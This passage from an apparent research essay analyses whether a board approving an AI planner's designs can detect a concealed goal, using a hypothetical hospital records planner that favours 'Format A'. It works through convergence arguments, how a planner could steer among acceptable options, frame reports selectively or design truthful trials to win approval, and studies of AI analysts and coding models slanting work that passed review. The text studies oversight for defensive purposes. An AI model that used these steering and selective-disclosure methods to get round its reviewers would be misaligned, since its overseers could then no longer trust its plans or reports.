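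The check doesn't depend on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, though. The board can reject a plan for including one small maintenance contract, well before there is any prospect of catastrophe. So Thorstad's doubts about the last step, which matter most for predictions of takeover, largely don't affect the check. His distinction between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit does, because the check can only detect what planners put in their plans.

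Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help achieve its ends. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his own ends, but he is not likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take and he would probably fail. Some people answer that gaining power would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who claims to know that the downsides are small is claiming to know something about the agent's desires, which were assumed to be unknown.

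He then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and represents its desires as a function that assigns a number to each way the world could be. He draws these desires at random and asks which choices become more likely than 1/n when Sia has n options. He finds that Sia will tend to leave less up to chance, to keep its present desires, and to make choices that give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. The bias towards keeping present desires is disputed, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

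The bias towards having more choices later resembles what Turner and colleagues proved, and they would call it power-seeking. Gallow thinks the label is misleading because keeping choices open is not the same as surviving or gaining resources, although they can overlap in a particular decision. The difference matters to an approver, who can audit funds, contracts and access much more easily than future choices. The other biases are no easier to use. One is a bias towards leaving little to chance, but a good plan for a hospital system does that too, so the board would have to work out whose purposes the caution served.

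People who doubt convergence usually offer this as reassurance about takeover. But if convergence is weak, the board also learns less when a plan passes the check. Suppose the board could hire from a pool of 200 planners, of which 100 have a concealed goal, and the check never makes a mistake about what is in a plan. If convergence is strong, perhaps 90 of the planners with concealed goals write power-seeking into their plans. The check catches those and passes 110 planners, of which 10, or about 9 per cent, have a concealed goal. If convergence is weak and only 20 seek power, the check passes 180 planners, of which 80, or about 44 per cent, have a concealed goal. These numbers are invented, but in general, when fewer of the planners with concealed goals seek power, they make up a larger share of the planners that pass.

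### Irreparable harm and the loss of power

Whether the 80 undetected planners matter depends on the third premise, which resembles a conjecture by Alexander Turner, the theorem's lead author. Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020), proposed in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". He uses "catastrophe" to mean something that destroys people's ability to get what they want. A goal is unaligned, roughly, if an agent could pursue it perfectly without doing what people want.

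He bases the conjecture on two sub-claims. The first is that as long as people still control the future, their long-term prospects remain fairly good, so no catastrophe has happened. The second is that, realistically, agents have an incentive to take control from people only to gain power for their own goals. He says he is fairly sure of the second.

The conjecture also relies on a distinction between two kinds of catastrophe. A value-specific catastrophe is terrible only from the standpoint of particular values. For an agent that cares only about universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe, the first tied shoe is a catastrophe of this kind. An objective catastrophe destroys the ability of many different agents to get what they want, whether or not those agents exist. Turner compares it to breaking a fish tank, which destroys a fish's ability to live there even if the tank was empty. He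 thinks most catastrophes for humans are objective, because people value many things, a disaster in one place needn't spoil what happens elsewhere, and people can build a better future if they have energy, time, resources and competence.

The conjecture is attractive to the board because, if human catastrophes are mostly objective, it can guard against them without a complete account of human values, just as it can look for convergent behaviour without knowing the planner's goal. The spread of Format A, by contrast, would be a catastrophe only for someone with extremely unusual values.

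Turner admits several exceptions to the conjecture. A goal that is best served by doing nothing is unaligned but causes no catastrophe. An "evil" goal, which values harming people for its own sake, leads to catastrophe, but not because the AI seeks power. An AI might mismanage a power grid and set off a nuclear war. The conjecture also covers only a single capable AI acting on the world, so it leaves out structural risk, meaning the broader consequences of many people deploying similar systems. The last two exceptions could arise from approved plans. A careless plan for a power grid might gain the AI nothing, and a planner that writes plans for hundreds of authorities has effects that no single board would see.

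Even if the conjecture is true, it also doesn't follow that the check is enough. One commenter pointed out that people teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, but this doesn't mean they would survive if they had it. Similarly, unaligned goals might usually lead to catastrophe through power-seeking, and still lead to it another way if someone blocks power-seeking. The commenter suggested a clearer wording, which says that if a goal isn't evil and its best policy is catastrophic, then power-seeking is the reason. Even this wording describes the best policy for an agent that nobody is checking. An approver who rejects power-seeking plans changes which plan is best for the planner, and the conjecture doesn't cover the new plan.

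Another commenter worried that an agent told to avoid objective catastrophes would still have an incentive to take power from humans in a way that fell just short of one. Turner answered that he wasn't thinking of optimising directly for avoiding such catastrophes, and his proposals penalise an agent for changes in its power.

Turner argues that human values are not so delicate that one past event could spoil a whole universe. A reader objected that people do feel extreme suffering could do this, and that some past harm may be too large for later good to outweigh. On a smaller scale, if faulty conversion code deleted allergy records and patients died as a result, the authority would keep all its powers but could not repair the harm. So the third premise is plausible only for harm to humanity's long-run prospects, and the board would still need an ordinary safety review for everything else.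 Even when a choice can be reversed, people may leave it in place because later work has come to depend on it.

The premise is still useful with these restrictions. For example, it is hard to describe how one data format, chosen openly by a board that can change its mind, would permanently ruin humanity.

### Recognising power without knowing the goal

The premise about harm concerns what people lose, while the check covers what the AI gains, and the two can differ. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who would each accept whatever any one of them suggested. Each of them has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. When people want different things and will not defer, one person's gain is at least partly another's loss. People can also lose power that the AI doesn't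 gain, for example if a plan gave one supplier control of all health data.

Even if the board considers only the AI's gains, it needs a way to tell when a plan gives the AI more power. Tarsney uses decision trees, in which an agent moves through a series of choices and chance events until it reaches an outcome. At each point, the agent could bring about any of a set of lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to the outcomes. In the simplest sense, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and others besides.

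He then considers an agent with randomly generated goals. The agent is equally likely to favour any outcome, and it could have any pattern of preferences except indifference to everything. Tarsney proves that this agent is more likely to choose the position with the extra lotteries than the one without them. If the larger set of lotteries extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger set. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent collects rewards from state to state, but Tarsney's result supports the first premise without that assumption.

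It also supports the simplest version of the check. If two plans are identical except that one also gives the AI a budget it may use or ignore, the board can see that this plan gives the AI more power without knowing the AI's goals. But Tarsney points out that in nearly all real choices, each option opens some possibilities and closes others. He proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

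His proof uses a pair of positions, which are easiest to follow with four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent may strike out one outcome, and the remaining three are then equally likely. In the second, it may pick a favourite, which gets a probability of 1/2 while the other three get 1/6 each. An easy-to-please agent regards three of the outcomes as perfect (worth 1) and one as worthless (0). A hard-to-please agent regards one as perfect and three as worthless. Their expected values are:

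| Agent | Strike out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easy-to-please agent wants the power to prevent the one outcome it considers bad, while a hard-to-please agent wants the power to promote the one outcome it considers good. Someone who doesn't know which kind of agent they are dealing with can't tell which of these powers it would seek.

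In the hospital case, one plan might let the AI veto a future change to the records system, while another might give it funds to promote a change of its choice. The board cannot rank these plans without knowing the goal, but it may not need to, because it can refuse both. Tarsney's result becomes a problem when every workable plan gives the AI some power. Suppose the system needs an AI component to match duplicate records, and rival designs give that component different permissions. The board then has to compare different kinds of power, and no measure that ignores the goal will always compare them correctly.

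Refusing everything would also be too strict. On Tarsney's account, free information never reduces what an agent can bring about and may increase it, so even learning counts as a way to gain power. An honest planner has to learn a great deal about fourteen hospitals. The approver therefore needs some understanding of the task to decide how much learning is normal for it.

Tarsney thinks that convergence predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such a chance would tempt almost any agent with goals, unless it already expected to do very well or stood to lose a great deal by trying. In a world with many powerful parties, where pursuing power is risky and means giving up other desirable things, convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what an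 agent will do.

Checking only for convergent behaviour is best supported for plans that could give an AI overwhelming power, which are the plans where a mistake would matter most. If the plan is for a regional records system, which offers no such prospect, there is much less reason to expect a planner with a concealed goal to reveal itself by seeking power.

### Goals that the plan itself satisfies

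Some goals give an agent almost no reason to acquire anything. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing advanced technology would be irrational because it would delay the milk. A planner can be in the same position when the deliverable itself satisfies its goal. If it only wants its own designs to use Format A, its goal is met when it hands over the design, or at the latest when the board approves it, and money or computing power would add nothing. This is consistent with the theorem by Turner and colleagues. In the small case, X is the best end state one time in three, and an agent that wants X has no use for a choice between Y and Z.

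The hospital planner's broader goal is to get every hospital in the world to use Format A. Power would help with that, so the first premise is true of this planner. But if it asked for a maintenance contract, it could lose the board's approval, and with it the fourteen hospitals that it can move to Format A without asking for anything. If it expects more briefs like this one, or expects other regions to copy the design, it can make progress toward its goal through the ordinary content of its plans. The second premise is then false.

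A defender of the check can reply that such a planner does no irreparable harm, since the authority can still change formats. That may well be true, but it depends entirely on the third premise. An honest planner would also pass the check, so a pass would not help the board tell which of the two it had hired.

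## Biased choices among acceptable designs

Besides the data format, the health authority's brief leaves open where to keep the records, whose software to buy, how to convert the old files, which hospitals should move first and how to train the staff. The planner has to settle all six questions to complete the plan, and if it has a concealed goal, it can pick the acceptable answers that help that goal most.

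### How much the open choices are worth

Suppose the board and its evaluating systems would accept any of four options for each of six decisions. For the data format, the plan might store records in Format A or Format B and exchange them in either format, which gives four options. If every combination of options across the six decisions works, the acceptable set contains 4⁶ = 4,096 plans. Selecting one of them takes 12 bits of information, because 2¹² = 4,096, and the planner supplies all 12.

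We can estimate the benefit of this freedom to the concealed goal by scoring each option on how much it would help and adding up the scores of the chosen options. We draw each option's score independently from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. A planner that ignores the goal gets a total of 0 on average. The highest of four draws averages about 1.03, so a planner that favors the goal in all six choices totals about 6 × 1.03 ≈ 6.2. The totals of randomly chosen acceptable plans have a standard deviation of √6 ≈ 2.45, so the steered plan is about 2.5 standard deviations better for the goal than the average acceptable plan.

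The same calculation for other numbers of options gives:

| Options per decision | Acceptable plans | Average value of the best option | Gain over six decisions | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 0.56 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 729 | 0.85 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 1.03 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 262,144 | 1.42 | 8.5 | 3.5 |

An approver who cuts the options for each decision from four to two removes more than 98 per cent of the acceptable plans but only about 45 per cent of the planner's gain. The number of decisions matters more. Twelve decisions with four options each would give the planner a gain of about 12.4, twice the gain from six. So a brief that leaves many small matters open can give a planner more room to pursue its concealed goal than one that leaves a single large matter open.

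These figures assume that the goal depends equally on all six decisions. If it depended only on the data format, the planner would gain nothing from the other five decisions, and its total gain would be 1.03 standard deviations. The hospital planner's case falls between these two, because the choice of supplier or training course might help Format A a little. Real decisions also constrain one another. For example, a supplier's software might work with only one format, which would leave fewer acceptable designs.

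Options usually differ in merit too. Suppose each option's merit is a second standard normal draw, unrelated to its value for the goal. An honest planner picks the best option on merit, which averages 1.03 per decision, and its choices do nothing for the goal on average. A planner that wants both could score each option as

c × merit + s × value to the goal, with c² + s² = 1.

This combined score also has a standard normal distribution, so the best of four still averages 1.03. The chosen option has an average merit of c × 1.03 and an average value to the goal of s × 1.03. With equal weights, the planner gets 71 per cent of the maximum on each. With c = 0.95, it gives up only 5 per cent of the honest planner's merit and still gets 31 per cent of the largest possible gain for its goal. That gain totals about 1.9 over the six decisions.

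A little steering sacrifices little merit, because a small weight on the goal mostly changes decisions where the leading options are nearly tied. To detect it from the plan's quality, an approver would have to notice a 5 per cent loss of merit in a field where competent engineers disagree. The planner could not steer the plan at all if the board could identify the best option for every decision and insisted on it. If the board could only confirm that each choice was among the best two on merit, the planner could still gain 3.4.

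The board also receives only one plan. A planner choosing at random would produce any particular plan one time in 4,096, so this plan's low probability isn't evidence of bias. To detect bias, the board would need to know what comparable planners without the suspected goal choose for the same brief.

### Experiments that give an AI a leaning

The calculation assumes that a planner would use this freedom and that reviewers would pass the result. Data analysis is convenient for testing both assumptions because an analyst must choose what to measure, whom to include and which statistical model to fit. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but different beliefs. One question was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph stating a pro- or anti-immigration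 view. All the agents were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

The two groups' estimates of the effect of a one-point rise in the immigrant share differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. Human researchers with opposing views on immigration had differed by 2.8 points on the same data. Across four questions, 137 of the 160 reports passed an AI review for major errors, and the 2.0-point gap includes only reports that passed. People with doctoral-level statistical training also reviewed 40 of the reports. Each report had three reviewers, and for 31 reports a majority of the three found no major error.

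In the agents' logs, the pro-immigration agents were more likely than the anti-immigration agents to measure immigration by the flow of new arrivals. Analyses that used this measure tended to find a positive effect on welfare support, while those that used the stock of immigrants already in the country tended to find a negative one. When two agents got nearly the same negative result from a simple model, the anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected differences between countries and added more controls. The groups barely differed in the first round but differed more as they went on. The agents then widened the gap by choosing which analysis to report. A planner could steer its plan in both ways, since it usually decides which options to work out in detail and which one to recommend.

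Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a much weaker effect from belief alone. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, including one on whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible shifted the conclusions only modestly. Telling the model to look for supporting analyses had a much larger effect. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset.

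The reviews also differed in how much the reviewers saw. Bertran and colleagues used an AI auditor that read the full record of each analysis, including the code. It rejected 57 per cent of the analyses with the most confirmation-seeking instructions and 23 per cent of those with neutral ones. These rejections narrowed the differences between the groups but did not remove them. The reviewers in the study by Miao and colleagues saw only a summary about as detailed as a published paper.

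The two studies differ on how much a stated belief can affect an AI's work, but in both, an AI with a leaning could produce slanted work that passed review. A concealed goal is an aim, not just a belief, so the instructions to seek confirmation are probably a closer comparison than the stated beliefs. In both studies the experimenters supplied the leaning, whereas studies of code generation test for biases that nobody asked for.

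### Whether coding models favour their providers

Programs often rely on outside services to store files, translate text or send messages. Several companies sell each kind of service, and some of them also train the models that write the code. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) built VIBench, a benchmark that measures whether models favour the services of the companies behind them. It covers 20 scenarios, each with several providers whose documented services would do the job. They tested ten models affiliated with Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba or OpenAI, and grouped OpenAI with Microsoft because the two companies are partners. As controls, they used three models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which are not affiliated with any provider in the benchmark.

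In the direct part of the test, the models answered single requests for code. Each scenario had four small tasks, and each task came in three forms: a plain description, a partly written program to complete, and a request that listed suitable services from several providers. The 13 models answered each request five times, producing 15,600 programs. In the agentic part, a model used tools to build a ten-file program over many steps. Seven of the affiliated models and the three controls completed 2,000 of these runs in total. Four of the ten files matched the four small tasks, so Catal and colleagues could compare the two settings.

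They calculated each model's bias in two steps. For scenario s, the difference is

δ(s) = p(s) − p₀(s),

where p(s) is how often the model used its own provider's services and p₀(s) is how often the controls used the same provider's services. The model's bias is then the weighted average

VIB = Σ w(s) × δ(s),

where w(s) is the share of the model's outputs that came from scenario s. An output that used services from two providers counted as half for each. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, used Google services in 47.0 per cent of its direct answers. The controls did so in 32.0, 33.7 and 18.9 per cent, an average of 28.2, which leaves a bias of 18.8 percentage points.

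| Model | Provider | Direct requests (points) | Agentic work (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI/Microsoft | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI/Microsoft | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
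| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | not tested |

All of these results are statistically significant except the direct ones for GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. In direct requests, six models favoured their provider, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova-2 Lite used their own provider's services significantly less than the controls did. The average bias across all ten models was only about 3 points. The agentic results were more consistent. All seven models tested favoured their provider, and the average bias for these seven was about 17 points, up from about 5 in direct requests.

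Some of that increase comes from changes in the controls. GPT-5.4 used OpenAI and Microsoft services slightly less in agentic work (26.8 per cent, down from 27.7), but the controls' use of them fell more, from about 27 to 20 per cent, so GPT-5.4's measured bias rose. Gemini 2.5 Flash's increase came mostly from the model itself, whose use of Google services rose from 47.0 to 71.4 per cent.

The bias also depended on the form of the request. In direct requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of about 30 points when the request named no services, and none when it listed suitable alternatives. In agentic work, the same model's bias was 39 points with or without a list, so an approver who lists the options in a brief may not remove the bias. For Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Flash, adding a list to direct requests raised the bias from zero to 9 points, perhaps because the model rarely recalled Alibaba's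 services unless the request listed them.

Even the order of the list could have a large effect. Catal and colleagues randomised the order in the main experiment, then tested its effect separately on four of the affiliated models. In agentic work, these models used their own provider's services 67.3 per cent of the time when that provider was listed first and 30.2 per cent when it was listed last. This 37-point difference is nearly as large as the biggest bias in the table, and it is hard to see what goal it would serve.

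### Persistence into unrelated files

Four of the other files in each agentic program had little to do with the main task. In a messaging program, for example, these later files summarised text, checked it for unsafe content, translated it and stored records. Catal and colleagues measured how much a model's own provider appeared in these files when the model had used that provider's services for the first file. The figure was 90.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started with Google in 149 of 197 runs. It was 79.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini, 66.1 for Nova Pro and 51.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

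Catal and colleagues did not subtract the control results from these percentages, although they had for the main measure, so the percentages are easy to misread. A model that uses Google for most things will use it in later files whatever it did in the first one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 51.2 per cent is close to its 48.5 per cent rate in the main files, so it may reflect no carry-over, although the tasks are different. Qwen 3.6 Plus used Alibaba's services in only 4.4 per cent of its work on the main files, but when it started with Alibaba, it used Alibaba 77.8 per cent of the time in the later files. This suggests that the first choice affected the later ones, but the figure comes from only nine runs.

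An honest engineer might also prefer to stay with one provider, because a program that uses a single company's services needs only one account and one set of passwords. In the hospital case, a planner that had chosen Format A for patient records would have a good reason to use it for laboratory results as well. One biased early decision can therefore lead to later choices that favor the same option and are each sensible on their own, even if the planner never considers its concealed goal again.

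### Replacing services in existing code

An earlier study, *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), examined how concentrated models' choices of provider are and whether models keep to choices the user has already made. It tested seven models from 2024 on 17,014 coding requests covering 30 scenarios. For requests to write new code, it measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model uses every provider equally and approaches 1 when it uses only one of many. The median was 0.80, the value a model would get if it divided its work equally among four of twenty providers and ignored the rest. More than 78 per cent of the speech recognition programs used Google.

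The other requests included a program that already used a particular service and asked the model to debug it, translate it into another programming language, remove useless code, or add tests or a new function. The models replaced the service with another provider's in about 2 per cent of responses (11,582 of 571,057). This happened most often in translation and debugging, where models tend to rewrite more of the program, and in only 0.3 per cent of responses that added tests or functions.

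The study began when one of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a speech recognition program that was missing a few lines. The program used Dragonfly, a free, open-source tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's paid service instead, while GPT-3.5 restored the missing lines. But many replacements didn't favour the model's own developer. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced a Google Cloud service with a free image library. Google was the most common replacement overall, but it accounted for only 14.9 per cent of replacements.

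These cases differ from a choice that the brief left open. Someone who asks for a bug fix presumably wants to keep the same service, so a program that replaces it arguably fails the brief. But reviewers may not notice. Zhang and colleagues showed 50 people with research or development experience some requests and the altered programs that models had returned, and 87 per cent of their votes rated the programs acceptable. When the researchers pointed out a replacement, 60 per cent of the participants thought it undermined the user's right to choose. A board reviewing its planner's conversion code might similarly approve a change it would have rejected if someone had mentioned it.

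Instructions helped when they were specific. The researchers tested them on a smaller set of requests, chosen to include many that caused replacements. Telling the model which service to keep cut the replacement rate by about 20 percentage points on average, but telling it to answer fairly and objectively raised the rate in all seven models. For new code, asking for five versions with different services made the model's choices less concentrated on a few services, but the user then had five programs to compare.

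### What could explain the tilt

Popularity explains a lot of these choices. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Google services in 44.7 per cent of its direct answers and Amazon services in 11.8 per cent. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small used Google services in 41.7 per cent and IBM services in 3.2 per cent. Models learn from public code, and some services appear in it much more often than others. A high Gini index is therefore weak evidence of bias towards a provider, since a model that always chose the best-known service could also have one.

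Subtracting the controls removes the effect of popularity to the extent that all the models learnt from similar public code, but not the effect of differences in what each developer added. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained its model, by accident or on purpose, on high-quality examples that use its own services. Such a model could use Google's services more often than the controls do without having any aim. Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' choices with market share. Amazon had 32 per cent of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure had 23, but more than 30 per cent of the models' cloud-hosting code used Amazon and only 2 per cent used Azure. Popularity among customers therefore can't be the whole explanation, though popularity in the training data still might be, because the test programs were mostly in Python and Microsoft's customers may often use other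 languages.

The choice of controls is another source of uncertainty. In agentic work, Mistral's model used Google services 41.8 per cent of the time and xAI's used them 17.8 per cent of the time, so models with no affiliation can differ by 24 percentage points. The reported confidence intervals don't account for this variation, because Catal and colleagues resampled tasks and runs but always kept the same three controls. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which showed the largest effect, still used Google services almost 30 points more than the control that used them most. For GPT-5.4, the same comparison leaves a difference of less than 2 points.

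Some preferences seem to depend on more than how often a name appears in the training data. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers told models either their true identity or a false one, then measured whether they favoured GPT over Claude. On average, 91 per cent of answers favoured GPT when the models were told their true identity, and less than 1 per cent did when they were told a false one. A sentence in the instructions can't change what a model learnt in training, so the preference must have depended partly on which model it took itself to be. But the experiment measured general preferences between models, and a model might not act on such a preference when it writes code.

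Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to rank the providers for each scenario, and compared the rankings with the providers used in the models' code. The two had a significant positive correlation in only about 8 per cent of cases. A model may draw on different parts of its training when it discusses services and when it writes programs, so the mismatch isn't necessarily a sign of concealment. But an approver who asks a planner which options it favours could get an answer that doesn't match its plans, even if the planner isn't hiding anything.

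The provider studies are good evidence that models can consistently favour some workable options without being asked to, but they are not evidence of a concealed goal. Catal and colleagues warn against inferring intent from their results. The code also names the service it uses, so the choice itself is visible. Neither study tested what a model would do if choosing its provider's service worked against that provider, so the results can't show whether the model chooses the service out of habit or to benefit the provider.

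## Selective framing of information given to approvers

Anyone who reads the hospital plan can see that it uses Format A, but the board's opinion of Format A depends largely on what else the planner tells the board. The planner also writes the report that recommends a design, so it can influence which designs the board will accept, as well as choose among those the board would accept anyway.

Selective framing means steering a decision by choosing which true statements to make, stress or leave out. Every report has to select facts, so selection alone doesn't show that a planner has a concealed goal. The hospital planner's selection serves a concealed goal if the planner would have written an equally accurate report that led with other facts had it wanted to spread Format B instead.

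### Omission, emphasis and the choice of tests

A planner can omit relevant facts. The hospital planner might know that two neighbouring regions are moving to Format B but not mention it. A planner can also include all the facts but emphasise some over others, for example by putting the lower cost of converting files to Format A in the summary and the higher cost of training staff on page 180. Finally, it can influence what anyone finds out. It might propose a trial of converting old files, where it expects Format A to do well, but no trial of searching for records across hospitals, where it expects Format B to do better.

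A rule requiring the planner to disclose everything it knows would prevent it from omitting information. The rule would do little about selective emphasis, and it would not supply results from trials that were never run.

True statements can also leave a reader with a false belief. "No hospital using Format A has lost records in a network failure" might be true because only two hospitals use it and neither has had a network failure. An evaluating system that checked each sentence against the facts would pass this one.

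### How a truthful test can win approval

The choice of test can steer even an approver who reasons perfectly and hears no lies. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both initially think a defendant is 30 per cent likely to be guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which investigation to run but must report the result truthfully.

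Suppose the board in the hospital case wants whichever design, Format A or Format B, would serve clinicians better. It will accept Format A only if it thinks that design is at least 50 per cent likely to be better, and its initial estimate is 30 per cent. Without further evidence, it chooses Format B. The planner wants Format A and is allowed to design one trial.

Of 100 regions like this one, Format A would be better in 30 and worse in 70. It would win a fully accurate trial only in those 30. The planner instead proposes a trial that Format A wins in those 30 and in 30 of the other 70, perhaps because the trial measures only how quickly hospitals can convert their old files. Format A then wins in 60 regions and is the better design in half of them. A board that sees it win is therefore exactly 50 per cent confident that it is better, and accepts it.

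In symbols, let q be the chance that Format A wins the trial when it is the worse design. The board's confidence after a win is

P(better | win) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This is at least 0.5 only if q is at most 3/7, so the chance of approval is at most 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. No other trial can give the planner a better chance. The board's confidence after a trial, averaged over all the possible results, has to equal its starting confidence of 0.3. If the board approves with probability a, and only when it is at least 50 per cent confident, then 0.5a can't exceed 0.3, so a can't exceed 0.6.

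This trial does not make the board any more likely to choose the better design. If the board had ignored the planner and chosen Format B every time, it would have picked the better design in 70 regions out of 100. With the trial, it is right in 30 of the 60 regions where it accepts Format A and in all 40 where it rejects Format A, which is also 70.

The board understands all of this. Kamenica (2019) limits the theory to decision-makers who know how the information was generated and respond rationally to it. The board accepts the design after a win because the evidence makes that reasonable. It also has some reason to trust the trial, since Format A loses in 40 regions. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) makes a similar point about an honest prosecutor, whose accusations are more believable because he is willing to admit that some defendants are innocent.

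The planner gains an advantage only if it has to report the trial's result truthfully. If it could claim whatever it liked, it would always claim a win for Format A, and the board would ignore it. The trial also has to pass some of the worse designs. In *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024), the prosecutor's best investigation flags every guilty defendant and a random 3/7 of the innocent ones, whereas a fully informative investigation would lead to a conviction only 30 per cent of the time. A planner can get the same effect without randomizing by measuring something only loosely related to what the board cares about.

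The board can protect itself by running its own trial or by setting a higher standard in advance. If the board's starting confidence in the planner's preferred design is p and it requires a higher confidence t, the planner can achieve an approval rate of at most p/t. With a starting confidence of 30 per cent and a standard of 75 per cent, the planner can get its design approved 40 per cent of the time, and the board then picks the better design in 90 regions out of 100. But the board would have to reject a design that it thought was 60 per cent likely to be better, and it might not keep to its standard when the time came.

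*Bayesian persuasion*, an economist's forum post that applies the model to persuasive AI, cautions that defining every possible state of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. A planner couldn't calculate the ideal trial for a real hospital system, but it would need little calculation to prefer a trial that it expected to support the option it favoured.

### When silence counts as bad news

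Economists have also studied what happens when one party already has evidence and decides whether to show it. The classic result favours the approver. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered sellers who can prove what they know or stay silent, but can't lie.

Suppose an independent laboratory has given a design a score of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, each equally likely, and the planner can show the score or withhold it. If the board assumed that a withheld score was average, it would treat it as 50. A planner with a 75 or a 100 would then show it, so the withheld scores would be 0, 25 or 50, with an average of 25. A planner with a 50 would then do better by showing it too. That would lower the average withheld score to 12.5, so a planner with a 25 would also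 show it. Only a planner with a 0 gains nothing by showing the score, so the board can treat a withheld score as 0, and withholding no longer helps the planner.

A sceptical board can reason this way without knowing the planner's goal. Because the planner has recommended Format A, the board can assume that any missing evidence counts against Format A. But the board must know that the evidence exists. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that the argument fails when the other side can't tell whether a silent party is withholding evidence or has none.

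To model this kind of doubt, Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, splits each possible state of the world into two versions, one in which the other party is informed and one in which it isn't. The same method works for the hospital board. Suppose the board now starts out 70 per cent confident that the Format A design is better, and would accept it without further evidence. A conclusive trial may or may not have taken place, and h is the chance that the planner has the result. The planner shows a result that favours Format A and withholds one that doesn't. If the planner is silent, the board's confidence becomes

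P(better | silence) = 0.7(1 − h) / (1 − 0.7h).

The numerator is the chance that the design is better and the planner has no result. The denominator is the chance of silence for either reason.

| Chance that the planner has the result | Board's confidence after silence | Board's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64% | Format A |
| 50% | 54% | Format A |
| 75% | 37% | Format B |
| 100% | 0% | Format B |

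The board accepts a silent planner's design until h passes 4/7, or about 57 per cent. When h is 50 per cent, there is a 15 per cent chance that the planner has a result showing its design to be worse, withholds it and gets the design accepted. If the board is more suspicious, with h at 75 per cent, it rejects every silent planner's design, including those from honest planners that never had a result to show.

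An AI planner makes h very hard to estimate, because it may have run ten thousand simulations or none before writing its report. If the board can't understand the plan, it might not know which simulations would be relevant, so it wouldn't notice that one was missing.

Asking the planner for its honest overall confidence doesn't solve the problem. Liang gives an example in which two people truthfully exchange their confidence in a claim, both say 50 per cent, and neither learns anything, although their combined evidence would have shown whether the claim was true. Suppose the planner knows which of two types of laboratory equipment its design supports, and the board knows which type the hospitals have bought. The design works only if the two match. Without the other's information, each can say only that the design is 50 per cent likely to work, so the board needs the planner to tell it which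 type the design supports rather than how confident it is.

### Selective reporting by AI scientist systems

AI scientist systems, which take a research project from the first idea to a finished paper, already decide which tests to run and which results to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on classifying sequences of coloured shapes, a task invented so that neither system could have seen it in training.

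In one experiment, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets on which to evaluate a new method. The datasets were divided into five levels of difficulty. The systems weren't told the levels, but they could see the best existing score on each dataset. The AI Scientist v2 made 47 per cent of its choices from the easiest level. Without the existing scores, it made 18 per cent from that level, close to the 20 per cent that an even spread would give. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty, and took the first four datasets on the list in 82 per cent of the runs where it made a choice.

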